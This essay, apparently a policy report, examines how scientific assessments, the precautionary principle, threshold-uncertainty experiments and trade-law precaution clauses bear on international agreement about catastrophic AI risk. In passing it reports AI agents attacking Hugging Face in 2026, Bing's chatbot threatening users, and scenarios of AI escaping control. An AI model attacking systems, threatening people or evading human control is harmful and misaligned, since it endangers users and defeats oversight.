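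The committee's members disagreed about the harm from small doses of radiation. Some scientists thought that even the smallest dose caused some additional cancers, while others thought that doses below a threshold might cause none. When very large populations receive very small doses, the choice between these assumptions could change the estimated deaths from many thousands to zero. The committee gave estimates under both assumptions.

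The committee's members also argued over whether to call for an end to nuclear testing, as the Soviet side wanted. The report said that ending contamination from nuclear explosions would benefit human health, but that such decisions lay outside the committee's work. This division between facts and policy, which Bengio defends today, kept American and Soviet scientists on the same committee in 1958.

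The committee passes the first of the three tests, since its members agreed on measurements while the dispute about harm continued. It fails the second. The report did not oblige any state to stop testing. The testing powers did pause later in 1958, but the Soviet Union had announced a suspension months before the committee reported, and it resumed testing in 1961. It is unclear whether the committee passes the third. A 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, and shared figures on fallout probably helped, but public alarm and the diplomacy that followed the Cuban missile crisis were also pushing states towards a ban.

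Pouget and colleagues think the committee's model would suit AI less well. Governments review the committee's drafts but do not approve them, as with the two AI reports. Pouget and colleagues believe this works partly because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic questions. That description fits the committee today better than it fits the committee of 1958, when the science was contested and the subject was nuclear weapons.

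A bigger difference is who holds the evidence. Any country with a laboratory could measure fallout in its own soil and milk, and so check what the testing powers claimed. But the companies that build the most capable AI models hold the evidence about them. The United Nations panel notes that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Assessing AI therefore requires more cooperation from these companies than the radiation committee needed from the armies testing bombs.

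### Why governments listen to some assessments

Ronald Mitchell, William Clark, David Cash and Nancy Dickson compared international assessments of environmental problems in *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006). They found that an assessment gains influence when its audience sees it as salient, credible and legitimate. An assessment is salient if it addresses questions the audience has to decide, credible if the audience trusts the science, and legitimate if the audience thinks the process was fair and took its interests into account. Audiences can judge the same report differently, so it may persuade one government but not another.

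Improving one of these qualities can weaken another. The *International AI Safety Report* is salient for governments worried about frontier models, and its long list of reviewers adds to its credibility. It is weaker on legitimacy, at least in its early form. Pouget and colleagues point out that only a few dozen countries, mostly rich ones, took part in the first edition, and that the British government alone set the procedures. The UN panel has a far better claim to represent the world, but to get it the panel had to cover many more subjects, which leaves less room for the risks that a treaty on frontier AI would address.

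Some audiences matter much more than others for an agreement on catastrophic risk. According to the UN panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. China nominated an expert to the *International AI Safety Report* and has two members on the UN panel. The United States is not on the report's list of nominating countries and voted against appointing the panel. Credibility may not be the obstacle, since American scientists contributed to both the *International AI Safety Report* and the panel's report, but the 117 votes for the panel in the General Assembly cannot make it legitimate to the US government.

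### Whether consensus understates the danger

A common objection to assessments written by consensus is that they include only the few weak claims that everyone will accept. Ressa more or less accepted this description. She told reporters that they were receiving "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation. She found even the minimum that all the members agreed on alarming.

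Any rule that requires strong evidence will exclude more claims about extinction than about fraud, even if extinction is the greater danger. Researchers can document fraud and cyberattacks because these have already happened, but for risks from future systems, Bengio and colleagues have to rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. Governments could therefore underrate the risk of extinction if they treat the agreed text as the experts' best estimate. The surveys of AI researchers have serious faults, but they at least record what respondents believe without requiring them to agree.

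However, the same filter also removes reassuring claims. Neither report promises that AI will stay under control, and a sceptic on the UN panel would not have persuaded the other members to call the danger negligible. The choice of subject can also make a report gloomier than its authors' average view, because a report only about risks will sound worrying even if every sentence is cautious. The Irish representative may have had this in mind in 2024.

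Outdated findings are probably a more serious problem than overly cautious ones. The UN panel cites research showing that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, it would double at least eight times between reports on a five-year cycle like the IPCC's. The two AI reports were produced much faster, but both came out before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The UN panel plans to publish short briefs on urgent subjects between its annual reports, which should help if its members can agree on them quickly.

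### From a shared finding to a shared duty

Even if every government accepts a finding, they may disagree about what to do. Both AI reports warn that developers cannot recall a model once they have published its weights. A government that fears misuse could see this as a reason to restrict publication, while one with no domestic AI industry could see it as a reason to want more open models, because a foreign company could never cut off its access. The UN panel makes both points and does not choose between them.

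To turn the finding into a duty, governments would have to decide which models to restrict, who would check compliance, and what countries that lose access would get in return. More research might narrow the first question. The others are about money and power, and governments could still disagree about them even if the science were settled.

An AFP journalist raised this problem with Bengio and Ressa at the July briefing, saying that the IPCC had spent its early decades mostly explaining the science and that "it didn't work". Bengio replied that the Global Dialogue exists to seek agreement on policy, and that scientists remain free to campaign outside the panel, as he and Ressa do. That is a fair answer about the panel's role, but it leaves policy agreement dependent on the Global Dialogue, which has so far produced only a summary.

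Resolution 79/325 also limits the panel and the Dialogue to the non-military domain, so neither can examine autonomous weapons or military uses of frontier models. Rival states may trust each other least on military AI, and the United States and China would have to produce any shared findings about it elsewhere.

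## Agreeing that the danger is uncertain

Governments that reject each other's estimates of catastrophic risk might still agree that none of them can rule a catastrophe out. They could adopt some measures on that basis without agreeing on a probability.

Scientists have already offered governments a sentence they could agree on. When the UN panel's report came out in July 2026, Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable (Le Poidevin, Reuters). Even someone who puts the risk at one in a million can accept that sentence, so governments could all sign it without settling what it commits them to do.

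### The argument, premise by premise

Written out in full, the argument runs:

- Advanced AI could cause severe and irreversible harm.
- Present evidence cannot exclude that harm.
- Governments that wait for better evidence may lose the chance to prevent it.
- The proposed measure is worth its cost.
- Governments should therefore adopt the measure now.

The claim that severe harm is possible has the most support, since few experts in the surveys ruled it out. But to call it possible, supporters need to describe how the harm could happen, not just imagine it. For loss of control, they can cite the Hugging Face attack as an example of part of the process, although nobody has shown how such an episode would become irreversible.

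It is hard to deny that present evidence cannot rule out the harm, but it cannot rule out many other harms either. For example, nobody can rule out that a ban on advanced AI would delay a vaccine the world later needs. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's view that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence "is not meaningful", because there are no past data to calibrate it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, nobody can rule out a catastrophe either. Yet they conclude that governments should not act on speculative estimates, so people who agree that the danger is uncertain can still support opposite policies.

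Whether governments would lose the chance to act by waiting depends on how suddenly the harm would arrive. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after nine successful launches had led engineers to neglect safety warnings. If AI systems escaped control just as suddenly, a good safety record would not protect anyone. If the harm built up slowly, smaller failures would come first and governments could respond to them. Waiting can also be useful. Kolstad (2005) points out in *Piercing the Veil of Uncertainty in Transboundary Pollution Agreements* that a single decision-maker who expects to learn more can be right to postpone action.

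Whether the measure is worth its cost depends on the probability that the parties had set aside. By the inequality *p* × *r* × *L* > *c*, a measure that costs 1 unit and removes a tenth of the risk of losing 10,000 units is worth adopting only if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.1%. A government that puts the probability at one in a million could consistently sign a statement that nobody can rule out a catastrophe and still refuse the measure. Treating the loss as infinite doesn't help, because every measure with any chance of preventing it would then pass, including measures that contradict each other.

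The parties need to agree that the probability of catastrophe is at least some minimum, such as one in a thousand. Above that minimum, their estimates can differ by any amount. This is easier than agreeing on a single estimate, but it still requires them to agree about probability.

### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle states this argument as a general rule. Its best-known weak version is in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This removes one excuse for doing nothing, but a government can still reject a particular measure as too expensive. Governments have since written versions of the principle into treaties, with mixed results in court.

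Strong versions of the precautionary principle require action. The 1998 Wingspread Statement, by a group of scientists, lawyers and environmental activists, calls for precautionary measures even when cause and effect are not fully established, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity. Under this rule, an AI developer would have to show that a model is safe before releasing it. Nobody can yet show this for the most capable models, so in practice the rule would ban their release.

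Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including the precaution itself. A country that gives up nuclear power because of the risk of accidents may burn more coal, which also kills people. A ban on advanced AI could prevent the development of drugs that would have saved patients' lives, or leave AI development to a less careful rival, so a strong version would forbid both banning the technology and releasing it. In Sunstein's view, people think the principle gives guidance only because they notice some dangers and overlook others. He did not object to weak versions, and proposed a narrower principle for catastrophes.

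The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied in 2006 that a strong principle makes sense if it applies only under certain conditions, which he took from Rawls. Decision-makers should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome when they have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond that guaranteed minimum, and the other options could have unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner added that the outcomes must be realistic, which excludes far-fetched fears.

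AI meets some of these conditions better than others. No one has reliable probabilities, and extinction is unacceptable to almost everyone. But many governments care a great deal about the gains from AI, including wealth, medicine and military strength. A government that believes its rival will build the technology anyway may also doubt that restraint guarantees it a tolerable minimum. Gardiner's principle would therefore persuade governments that already think the benefits are modest or can wait, but not those that most need persuading.

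Daniel Steel, another philosopher, answered Sunstein's objection more directly in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He requires consistency, meaning that the standard of evidence and harm used to justify a precaution must not also rule it out. If a scientifically plausible route to catastrophe is enough to justify restricting AI, the restriction must not have an equally plausible route to catastrophe. Among the precautions that pass this test, Steel prefers the least costly.

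Steel's version answers the objection that the principle forbids everything, because some precautions pass. A requirement to register large AI models, for example, could not plausibly cause a catastrophe. A long worldwide halt is harder to defend, because opponents can argue that it would push development into secret military programmes. Steel's version could therefore give divided governments a common reason to adopt mild measures, but when they considered severe ones they would still disagree about which danger is plausible.

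### Evidence before rules, or rules that produce evidence

Regulators face the same problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Capabilities change quickly while evidence about their risks comes slowly, so a government that insists on proof could always be regulating the previous generation of systems. Waiting too long could allow a catastrophe that nobody can undo, whereas a government can repeal a bad rule, although the firms and agencies that have adapted to it may resist.

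The dispute over how much evidence to demand sharpened in 2024. Critics of a California AI safety bill, including Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed it, objected that nobody had observed the harms it was meant to prevent. The same year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued in a web article that policymakers should require strong evidence of the risks before adopting "highly committal" policy. They proposed that researchers first classify the risks, measure how much AI adds to each, and work out which policies would suit which circumstances.

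Casper and colleagues answered that article in February 2025. They argue that the existing evidence is biased because companies choose what to disclose and researchers prefer effects they can easily measure. For example, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company never published a report on what went wrong. A regulator who relies on the available evidence will therefore overlook problems that researchers haven't measured or companies haven't disclosed.

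Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with a system, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but think it is a reason to hurry with process rules such as registration, risk assessments and incident reports, because these produce the missing evidence.

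The two camps are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and his co-authors objected to highly committal policy, but a duty to file a report commits a government to little. In a revised version of their case, which *Science* published in July 2025 with 20 authors, they wrote that policy should speed up the production of evidence. The camps still disagree about how much proof to demand before adopting stricter rules.

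Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence on AI with the delaying tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, and point out that five of the web article's 17 authors had industry ties that it did not disclose. Those ties are a good reason to check the article's argument, but they don't refute it. The tobacco and climate cases show that an industry can exploit a demand for proof, but in both cases the warnings proved right. A fair test of calls for more evidence would also include warnings that proved wrong.

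Process rules raise more security concerns between rival states than within one. A national regulator can order a company to describe its computing clusters and can keep the answer confidential. If the regulator had to pass the same description to a rival government, its country's security services would probably object. Governments may therefore need to share only test results or incident summaries, which would provide less evidence.

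### Bargaining behind a veil

If process rules work, governments will learn more about AI before they negotiate anything stricter, and according to one line of theory this could make agreement harder. The political scientist Oran Young argued that states agree more easily behind a "veil of uncertainty", before any of them knows whether a rule will help or hurt it. He took the idea from Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan, who had used it to explain how people agree on constitutions. People who don't know what position they will end up in have reason to choose rules that would be tolerable in any of them.

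Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, worked this out for three countries that share a pollution problem. A simplified version shows the mechanism. Each country *i* chooses an effort *q*ᵢ and receives

θᵢ × *Q* − *q*ᵢ²/2,

where *Q* is the three countries' total effort and θᵢ is what country *i* gains from each unit of it. One country has a θ of 1, another 2 and another 3, but at first none knows which it has. A country on its own makes an effort equal to its own θ. Countries in a treaty count one another's gains, so each makes an effort equal to the sum of their θs.

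Before the countries learn their values of θ, each expects its own to be 2. In a treaty of all three, each makes an effort of 6, so *Q* is 18 and each expects a payoff of 2 × 18 − 18 = 18. If one country leaves, it makes an effort of 2 and the other two reduce theirs to 4. *Q* falls to 10, and the leaver's expected payoff is 2 × 10 − 2 = 18. It gains nothing by leaving, so the treaty can hold.

Now suppose the countries learn their positions first. The country with a θ of 1 would get 1 × 18 − 18 = 0 inside the treaty but 1 × 11 − 0.5 = 10.5 outside it, so it stays out. The other two cannot sustain a treaty either, because the country with a θ of 2 gets 9.5 in the pair and 10 if everyone acts alone. No other pair holds, so every country acts alone, and better science in this model lowers their combined payoff from 54 to 29.

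The result is fragile. Behind the veil, each country expected to do exactly as well by leaving as by staying. With a fourth country in the same position, a treaty of all four would fail even behind the veil, since each would expect 32 inside and 38 outside. Finus and Pintassilgo confirm in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* that a full treaty need not form among more than three countries that have learned nothing. The commitment must also remain binding after the veil lifts, because the country with a θ of 1 would then do better to withdraw.

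Payments between countries can substitute for the veil. In the example, the country with a θ of 3 gets 36 inside the treaty and would get 22.5 if it left, so it could pay the reluctant country 11 to stay and still have more than if it left. Finus and Pintassilgo find that such transfers can turn differences between countries into an advantage, and Fujita finds that with side payments, it matters little whether countries negotiate before or after they learn. Kolstad replies that direct payments between governments are politically difficult. He measures how hard an agreement is to reach by the payment it would need, and in his two-country model uncertainty makes that payment smaller on average.

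There is less support for this in the historical record. Kolstad cites the economist Richard Cooper, who studied a century of public health agreements and concluded in 1989 that countries were unlikely to cooperate systematically while the costs were positive and the benefits uncertain. Governments first met to agree on quarantine rules in 1851, when doctors disagreed about whether cholera was contagious. They did not conclude an effective convention until 1892, after the discovery of the bacterium had largely settled the question. The scientific dispute did not help them agree, because everyone knew who would pay for quarantine. Britain, which had the largest merchant fleet, opposed strict rules.

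AI looks similar. Governments don't know who would suffer most from a loss of control, but they know that limits on the largest models would first affect the United States, which has the most computing power. Finus and Pintassilgo also find that the case against learning is weaker when countries are uncertain about the total benefits rather than about who receives them. Uncertainty about extinction is largely of that kind, because no country would gain from extinction. A veil of uncertainty might still help countries agree on rules about who may use AI for what, if neither the United States nor China could be confident of leading in ten years.

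### Games with a dangerous threshold

Models like these leave out the threshold that makes a catastrophe different from ordinary pollution, a point beyond which everyone loses a great deal at once. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested how such a threshold affects cooperation. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg to play a game in groups of ten, with ten groups playing each of its four versions.

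Each player had €11 to spend on chips for a common pool, plus €20 that they could not spend but could lose. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to every player. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each player lost a further sum. Before choosing how much to contribute, players proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

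In the basic version, the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15, and eight of the ten groups reached safety. When the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten did. When the loss was €15 but the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, the average group contributed only 77 chips. The result was much the same when both were uncertain. In these two versions, a spinning wheel set the threshold after the groups had contributed, and every group fell short.

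Suppose a player is deciding whether to buy one more €1 chip. If the threshold is 150 and the group has 149, the player gets back €15.05, made up of the €15 loss avoided and €0.05 paid back on the chip. Uncertainty about the size of the loss hardly changes this, because the average loss is still €15. But if the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip reduces the chance of disaster by only one in a hundred, which is worth €0.15 to the player. With the €0.05, the player gets back €0.20 for €1. The ten players together get back €2, so the group would do best to buy every chip up to 200, but each player does better by leaving the purchase to the others.

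More generally, an extra chip pays for the person who buys it if

loss ÷ width of the range + €0.05 ≥ €1.

With a loss of €15, this holds for ranges up to 15.8 chips wide. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) added three narrower ranges to see whether behaviour changed at that width.

| Where the threshold may lie | Width of range | Player's return on one €1 chip | Average group contribution | Groups certain to be safe |
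|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | €15.05 for the last chip needed | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| 145–155 | 10 | €1.55 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 |
| 140–160 | 20 | €0.80 | 117.4 | 0 of 10 |
| 135–165 | 30 | €0.55 | 112.9 | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | 100 | €0.20 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |

The six groups that did not contribute enough to guarantee safety in the 145–155 version still had a 30% to 80% chance of avoiding the loss. In the 140–160 version, no group had any chance of avoiding it. Players also kept their pledges less often when the threshold was uncertain. When it was certain, 98% contributed at least what they had pledged, compared with 18% when it was known only to lie between 100 and 200.

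These players chose only once, while governments meet repeatedly and see what the others have done. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, ran a ten-round game with 240 people in groups of six. When the threshold was known to be $120, nine of ten groups contributed enough to reach it. When it could lie anywhere between $0 and $240, only three of ten contributed $120, its average value. Some groups received a surprise warning halfway through that narrowed the range. Four of ten contributed $120 when the range narrowed to between $84 and $156, and seven of ten did when it narrowed to between $108 and $132. With so few groups, the increase from three to seven was not statistically significant.

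### Which uncertainty AI presents

With AI, both the loss and the threshold are uncertain. Players in the experiments coped well with an uncertain loss, but even the smallest possible loss, €10, was more than the roughly €5 that a fair contribution cost each player. Sceptics about AI think the loss may be zero. That possibility could discourage effort, and the experiments did not test it.

Less is known about the threshold. Nobody knows how capable or autonomous a system would have to be before people could lose control of it, and researchers have no agreed scale for measuring this. The threshold could also move, since better safeguards might make a given system less dangerous. If the experiments are a guide, narrowing this uncertainty slightly would do little for cooperation, and researchers may be far from narrowing it as much as the 145–155 version did. More evidence could also make an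 agreement harder to reach if it mainly showed which country was going to win.

Yet the formula gives some support to people who fear extinction, because a larger loss makes a wider range of possible thresholds tolerable. With the threshold anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, buying an extra chip would pay off if the loss were above €95. A government that took extinction seriously might therefore have enough reason of its own to keep contributing. But another government may doubt that any threshold exists. Suppose the loss is €500. A player who is sure the threshold exists gets back €5.05 per chip, but one who gives it a 10% chance of existing gets back only €0.55 and stops. The experiments tested shared uncertainty, since the students all watched the same wheel and knew the same odds. Governments dealing with AI also disagree about the odds.

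Having few players might help. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* points out that if a threshold can't be avoided unless a few large emitters act, each of them has a reason to act once it is confident that enough others will. The United States and China are in roughly that position on AI. But a state that keeps developing AI may gain revenue and military power with every step towards the danger. The games lacked that temptation, since a student who held back a chip saved a euro.

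These results do not translate directly to treaties. The players were mostly students risking small sums. They did not have to satisfy a parliament or an industry, and they could not inspect or punish one another. Only fear of the loss kept a group cooperating. The experiments are therefore good evidence against relying on fear alone when the threshold is very uncertain, but weak evidence about a treaty with penalties. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend enforcement, citing the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

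Governments could also choose a threshold themselves, such as a test result that triggers a duty, instead of waiting for scientists to find the real danger threshold. Everyone would then know where the chosen threshold was. But crossing it would not automatically bring catastrophe, so other states would have to penalize any state that did.

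## How precaution clauses have worked in trade disputes and treaties

Governments have written precaution into treaties for decades, and trade law provides the most detailed record of what happened when they relied on it. An exporter that loses sales has a reason to complain, and the government that blocked the goods then has to show judges how much evidence it had.

### What the clauses require

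Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* is the weak version of precaution described earlier, and many later clauses take their wording from it. Under Principle 15, states are to apply the precautionary approach "according to their capabilities". The Declaration isn't binding, and Principle 15 doesn't specify who must prove what or when a precaution should end.

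The World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health (the SPS Agreement) is much stricter. Article 2.2 bars governments from maintaining a protective measure "without sufficient scientific evidence", except under Article 5.7, which lets a government act provisionally on whatever relevant information it has when the evidence is insufficient. The government must then seek the missing evidence and review the measure within a reasonable period.

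Prevost (2005) explains why negotiators wanted the exception in Article 5.7. If inspectors find dangerous insects in a harbour, they hold the shipment without waiting for test results. Such a hold may last days or weeks, but governments have since used Article 5.7 to defend measures that lasted for years.

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, adopted in January 2000 under the Convention on Biological Diversity, gives importing countries more freedom. It governs trade in living modified organisms, such as genetically modified seeds and grain. Before the first shipment of a seed for planting, the exporter must notify the importing country, which has 270 days to decide. Under Article 10, failing to answer in time does not count as consent. Article 10.6 adds that a lack of scientific certainty about the extent of the harm does not prevent a country from restricting or banning the import. Article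 11.8 applies the same rule to crops for food, animal feed or processing.

| Clause | Who must produce the evidence | How long a measure may last |
|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration, Principle 15 | Not specified | Not specified, but the measure must be cost-effective |
| SPS Agreement, Article 5.7 | The government that restricts the import | Until a review within "a reasonable period of time" |
| Cartagena Protocol, Article 10.6 (seeds) | The exporter, if the importing government requires it | No limit, but the exporter can request a review if new evidence appears |
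| Cartagena Protocol, Article 11.8 (food and feed) | Largely left to the importing country's own law | No limit |

A government with doubts about a genetically modified crop could ban it indefinitely under the Cartagena Protocol, but would have to keep looking for evidence under the SPS Agreement.

### The beef hormone ban

The longest dispute over precaution in trade law is about beef from cattle given hormones to make them grow faster, as many American and Canadian farmers do. The European Community, which later became part of the European Union, restricted the practice in 1981 but let its members allow five hormones until it had studied them in detail. In 1988 it banned all five for growth promotion; a sixth was already illegal. The ban also covered imported meat, so the United States and Canada complained to the WTO.

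The science on the hormones was already politically contested in 1995, when the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, approved the use of five of them by 33 votes to 29. European governments argued that precaution had become a general rule of international law, and that a government could act before scientists around the world all agreed on the size of a risk. But they did not invoke Article 5.7, which covers only provisional measures, because they regarded their ban as permanent.

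The European Communities lost the WTO case *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* in January 1998. The Appellate Body, then the WTO's highest court, declined to decide whether precaution was a general rule of international law, but held that precaution could not in any case override the duty to base a measure on a risk assessment.

The Appellate Body still allowed a country to choose a higher level of protection than the international standard, and to rely on a minority of scientists if they are qualified and respected. It found the European studies too general because they showed that the hormones could cause cancer but did not examine the residues in meat from treated cattle. One expert, George Lucier, estimated that of every 110,000 women who developed breast cancer, one would do so because of hormones in meat. The judges did not think his estimate was enough, because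 he had not studied the residues himself.

The European Union missed its May 1999 deadline to comply. The United States then imposed 100% duties on European goods worth $116.8 million a year, the estimated annual harm to US exporters, according to the US trade representative's case summary, *Measures concerning meat and meat products (hormones)*. Canada suspended trade concessions worth C$11.3 million, according to the European Commission's *WT/DS48*. DTN (2025), an American farm news service, calls the American total small in the larger context of trade.

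In 2003 the European Union revised its ban. After commissioning new studies, it prohibited one hormone, oestradiol, permanently. It prohibited the other five provisionally, this time relying on Article 5.7. It then asked the WTO to rule that the American and Canadian duties should have ended.

### When evidence is insufficient

By the time of the revised ban, the Appellate Body had explained what Article 5.7 requires. In a 1999 case, *Japan – Agricultural Products*, Japan was trying to keep out the codling moth, an insect that damages fruit. It required American exporters to prove that their pest treatment worked on every variety of a fruit separately, so a treatment approved for one kind of apple was no help with the next. The Appellate Body set out four conditions for a provisional measure, all of which a government has to meet:

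1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The government bases the measure on the relevant information available.
3. It seeks the additional information needed for a more objective assessment of the risk.
4. It reviews the measure within a reasonable period.

Japan did not meet the last two conditions. It had not investigated whether the variety of the fruit made any difference to the treatment, and it had not reviewed its requirement in the four years since the SPS Agreement came into force. The judges thought the missing information would have been fairly easy to collect. Japan abolished the requirement at the end of 1999.

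The next case, *Japan – Apples* (2003), concerned the first condition. To keep out fire blight, a bacterial disease of fruit trees, Japan required American apple growers to have their orchards inspected three times a year and surrounded by a 500-metre buffer zone. Japan argued that some doubt remained about whether ripe, healthy-looking apples could carry the disease. The Appellate Body replied that scientific uncertainty is not the same as insufficient evidence. Evidence is insufficient if it is too scarce or too poor to allow an adequate assessment of the risk. Scientists had studied fire blight for about two hundred years, so Japan could not use Article 5.7 despite its remaining doubts.

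A government therefore has more freedom to act on a danger nobody has studied than on one researchers have studied for decades without fully agreeing. That makes some sense for fruit, because if two centuries of research had found no case of healthy apples spreading the disease, the remaining doubt was probably small. It makes less sense when experts have plenty of data but still disagree about whether the harm would be catastrophic.

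A WTO panel applied the same reasoning to genetically modified crops in *EC – Biotech* (2006). The United States, Canada and Argentina complained that the European Community had stopped approving new crops between 1999 and 2003, and that six of its members had banned crops it had already approved. The panel found that the Community had caused undue delay. It also rejected the national bans, because the Community's own scientific committees had assessed the crops, which showed that there was enough evidence to do so.

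The European side also pointed to the Cartagena Protocol. The panel did not consider itself bound to take the Protocol into account, because the three complaining countries were not parties to it. Importing countries had won a more generous precaution clause in the Protocol, but could not use it against the exporters they most wanted to restrain.

In October 2008 the Appellate Body ruled on the revised hormone ban and somewhat relaxed the test for when scientific evidence is insufficient. The lower panel had held that new research could make earlier evidence insufficient only if there was a "critical mass" of it. The Appellate Body ruled that new findings are enough if they cast so much doubt on the old assessment that it is no longer reliable, even if they do not overturn what scientists believed before. An international standard also does not settle whether the evidence is sufficient, since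 a country that wants more protection than it offers may need evidence that was not needed to set the standard.

That was the most useful ruling so far for a government relying on Article 5.7, but it didn't decide the case. InforMEA, a UN website on environmental treaties, reports that the Appellate Body could not complete its analysis and so did not rule on whether the revised ban was lawful. The 1998 ruling remained in force. The Appellate Body also found that the panel had made a mistake in choosing two experts who had worked on the international assessments that the European Union was disputing.

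### Mexico's maize

The most recent major case arose under the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada. In February 2023 Mexico banned genetically modified maize for tortillas and dough, and announced plans to gradually replace it in animal feed and processed food. Health was only one of its reasons. *Analysis of Dec. 20, 2024 Final Report in USMCA case*, by IATP, an advocacy group that works on farming and trade, connects the policy to wider efforts to make Mexico more self-reliant in food and protect native maize.

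A panel ruled against Mexico in December 2024. It accepted that Mexico could aim for zero risk, but only on the basis of an appropriate risk assessment. Mexico had presented, as its assessment, a database of documents without any analysis of their contents. The database contained no estimate of people's exposure to any hazard, although Mexico's argument depended on how much maize Mexicans eat.

The panel also ruled against the planned restrictions on feed and processed food, although Mexico had not yet put them into effect or set a date for doing so. The panel thought the announcement alone could affect trade, even though Mexico imported record amounts of American maize in 2023 and 2024. On this reasoning, a government that announces a precaution while it is still collecting evidence may already have to defend it.

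The United States won all seven of its claims against Mexico, according to USTR's *United States Welcomes Mexico’s Actions Towards Resolving USMCA Biotech Corn Dispute*, and Mexico bought $5.6 billion of American maize in 2024. Mexico declared the disputed measures void in February 2025. A month later, it amended its constitution to ban planting genetically modified maize, an activity the ruling had not covered.

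### Losing the case and keeping the measure

A government that loses a trade case can withdraw the measure, pay for keeping it, or look for another legal basis.

| Measure | Outcome of the case | What the government did next |
|---|---|---|
| European ban on hormone-treated beef | Lost in 1998; no finding on the revised ban in 2008 | Kept the ban |
| Japanese tests for each variety of fruit | Lost in 1999 | Abolished the requirement |
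| Japanese restrictions on apples because of fire blight | Lost in 2003, and again in 2005 after minor changes | Lifted the disputed restrictions |
| European delays and national bans on modified crops | Lost in 2006 | Had already resumed approvals; in 2015 gave members new grounds for banning cultivation |
| Mexican limits on modified maize | Lost in 2024 | Withdrew the limits on use, then banned planting |

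The European Union eventually eased its disputes over hormone-treated beef by granting trade concessions. DTN reports that a 2009 deal with the United States let it keep its ban in return for opening its market to more untreated beef. The quota for untreated beef was later 45,000 tonnes, and EUbusiness describes a further agreement to reserve 35,000 tonnes of it for American farmers. Canada suspended its dispute after 21 years, according to Euromeat News' *EU and Canada ended hormone-treated meat dispute after 21 years*, once a trade agreement allowed it to export 50,000 tons of hormone-free beef duty-free. Food Safety News' *EU protects food standards in agreement with U.S* (2025) reported that in August 2025 the European Commission still called its food safety rules a "clear red line" in talks with Washington.

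The ban survived because European voters disliked hormones in meat and the penalty was affordable, not because of Article 5.7. Japan had less reason to hold out, since few voters cared how exporters tested cherries. Each measure's fate seems to have depended more on its support at home and the cost of keeping it than on the strength of the science.

No government seems to have won a WTO case by relying on Article 5.7. In 2019 the Appellate Body let South Korea keep the restrictions it had placed on Japanese fish after the Fukushima nuclear accident, but on other grounds. The clause may still have discouraged complaints against measures that met its conditions, and this effect would not show up in the rulings.

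### Precaution at sea

Precaution clauses in trade agreements allow a government to protect itself from imports. Some ocean treaties go further and restrain the state whose activity might cause harm.

The London Convention of 1972 banned the dumping of listed substances at sea and allowed other waste with a permit. The London Protocol of 1996, which replaces the Convention for states that join it, requires its parties to ban the dumping of everything except a few listed kinds of waste, such as dredged mud, fish waste and old ships, and even these need a permit. Someone who wants to dump a new kind of waste now has to persuade the parties to add it to the list, whereas under the Convention someone had to show that the waste was dangerous before the parties would ban it. The Protocol's parties have added carbon dioxide, which companies can store beneath the seabed.

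The Protocol followed an argument over radioactive waste. Britain, Belgium, the Netherlands and Switzerland were sinking drums of low-level waste in the Atlantic, and scientists disagreed about whether it would cause harm. In 1983 the parties to the Convention voted to suspend the practice until experts had reviewed it. Britain and the United States voted against the resolution, which was not binding. British seamen's and transport unions then refused to handle the waste, so Britain had to stop. The experts did not settle the argument, and the parties extended the suspension in 1985. In 1993 they made the ban binding.

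That year a Russian government report revealed that the Soviet Union had secretly dumped radioactive waste, including submarine reactors, for decades. Other states had accepted Soviet denials because they could not check them.

The *Southern Bluefin Tuna* case of 1999 is closer to the problem of researching AI. Japan, Australia and New Zealand disagreed about whether the tuna stock was recovering. Japan began an experimental fishing programme, partly to collect evidence that would settle the question, and caught more than its last agreed quota. Australia and New Zealand argued that the experiment could damage the stock it was meant to measure.

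In the 1999 southern bluefin tuna case, which Australia and New Zealand brought against Japan, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said it could not settle the scientific dispute. It told the three countries to act with "prudence and caution", keep to their last agreed quotas, and do no more experimental fishing unless the others consented or the catch counted towards the fishing country's quota. Japan suspended its experimental programme, but a year later an arbitration tribunal ruled that it had no jurisdiction and cancelled the order. The countries later agreed in advance on rules for setting the catch.

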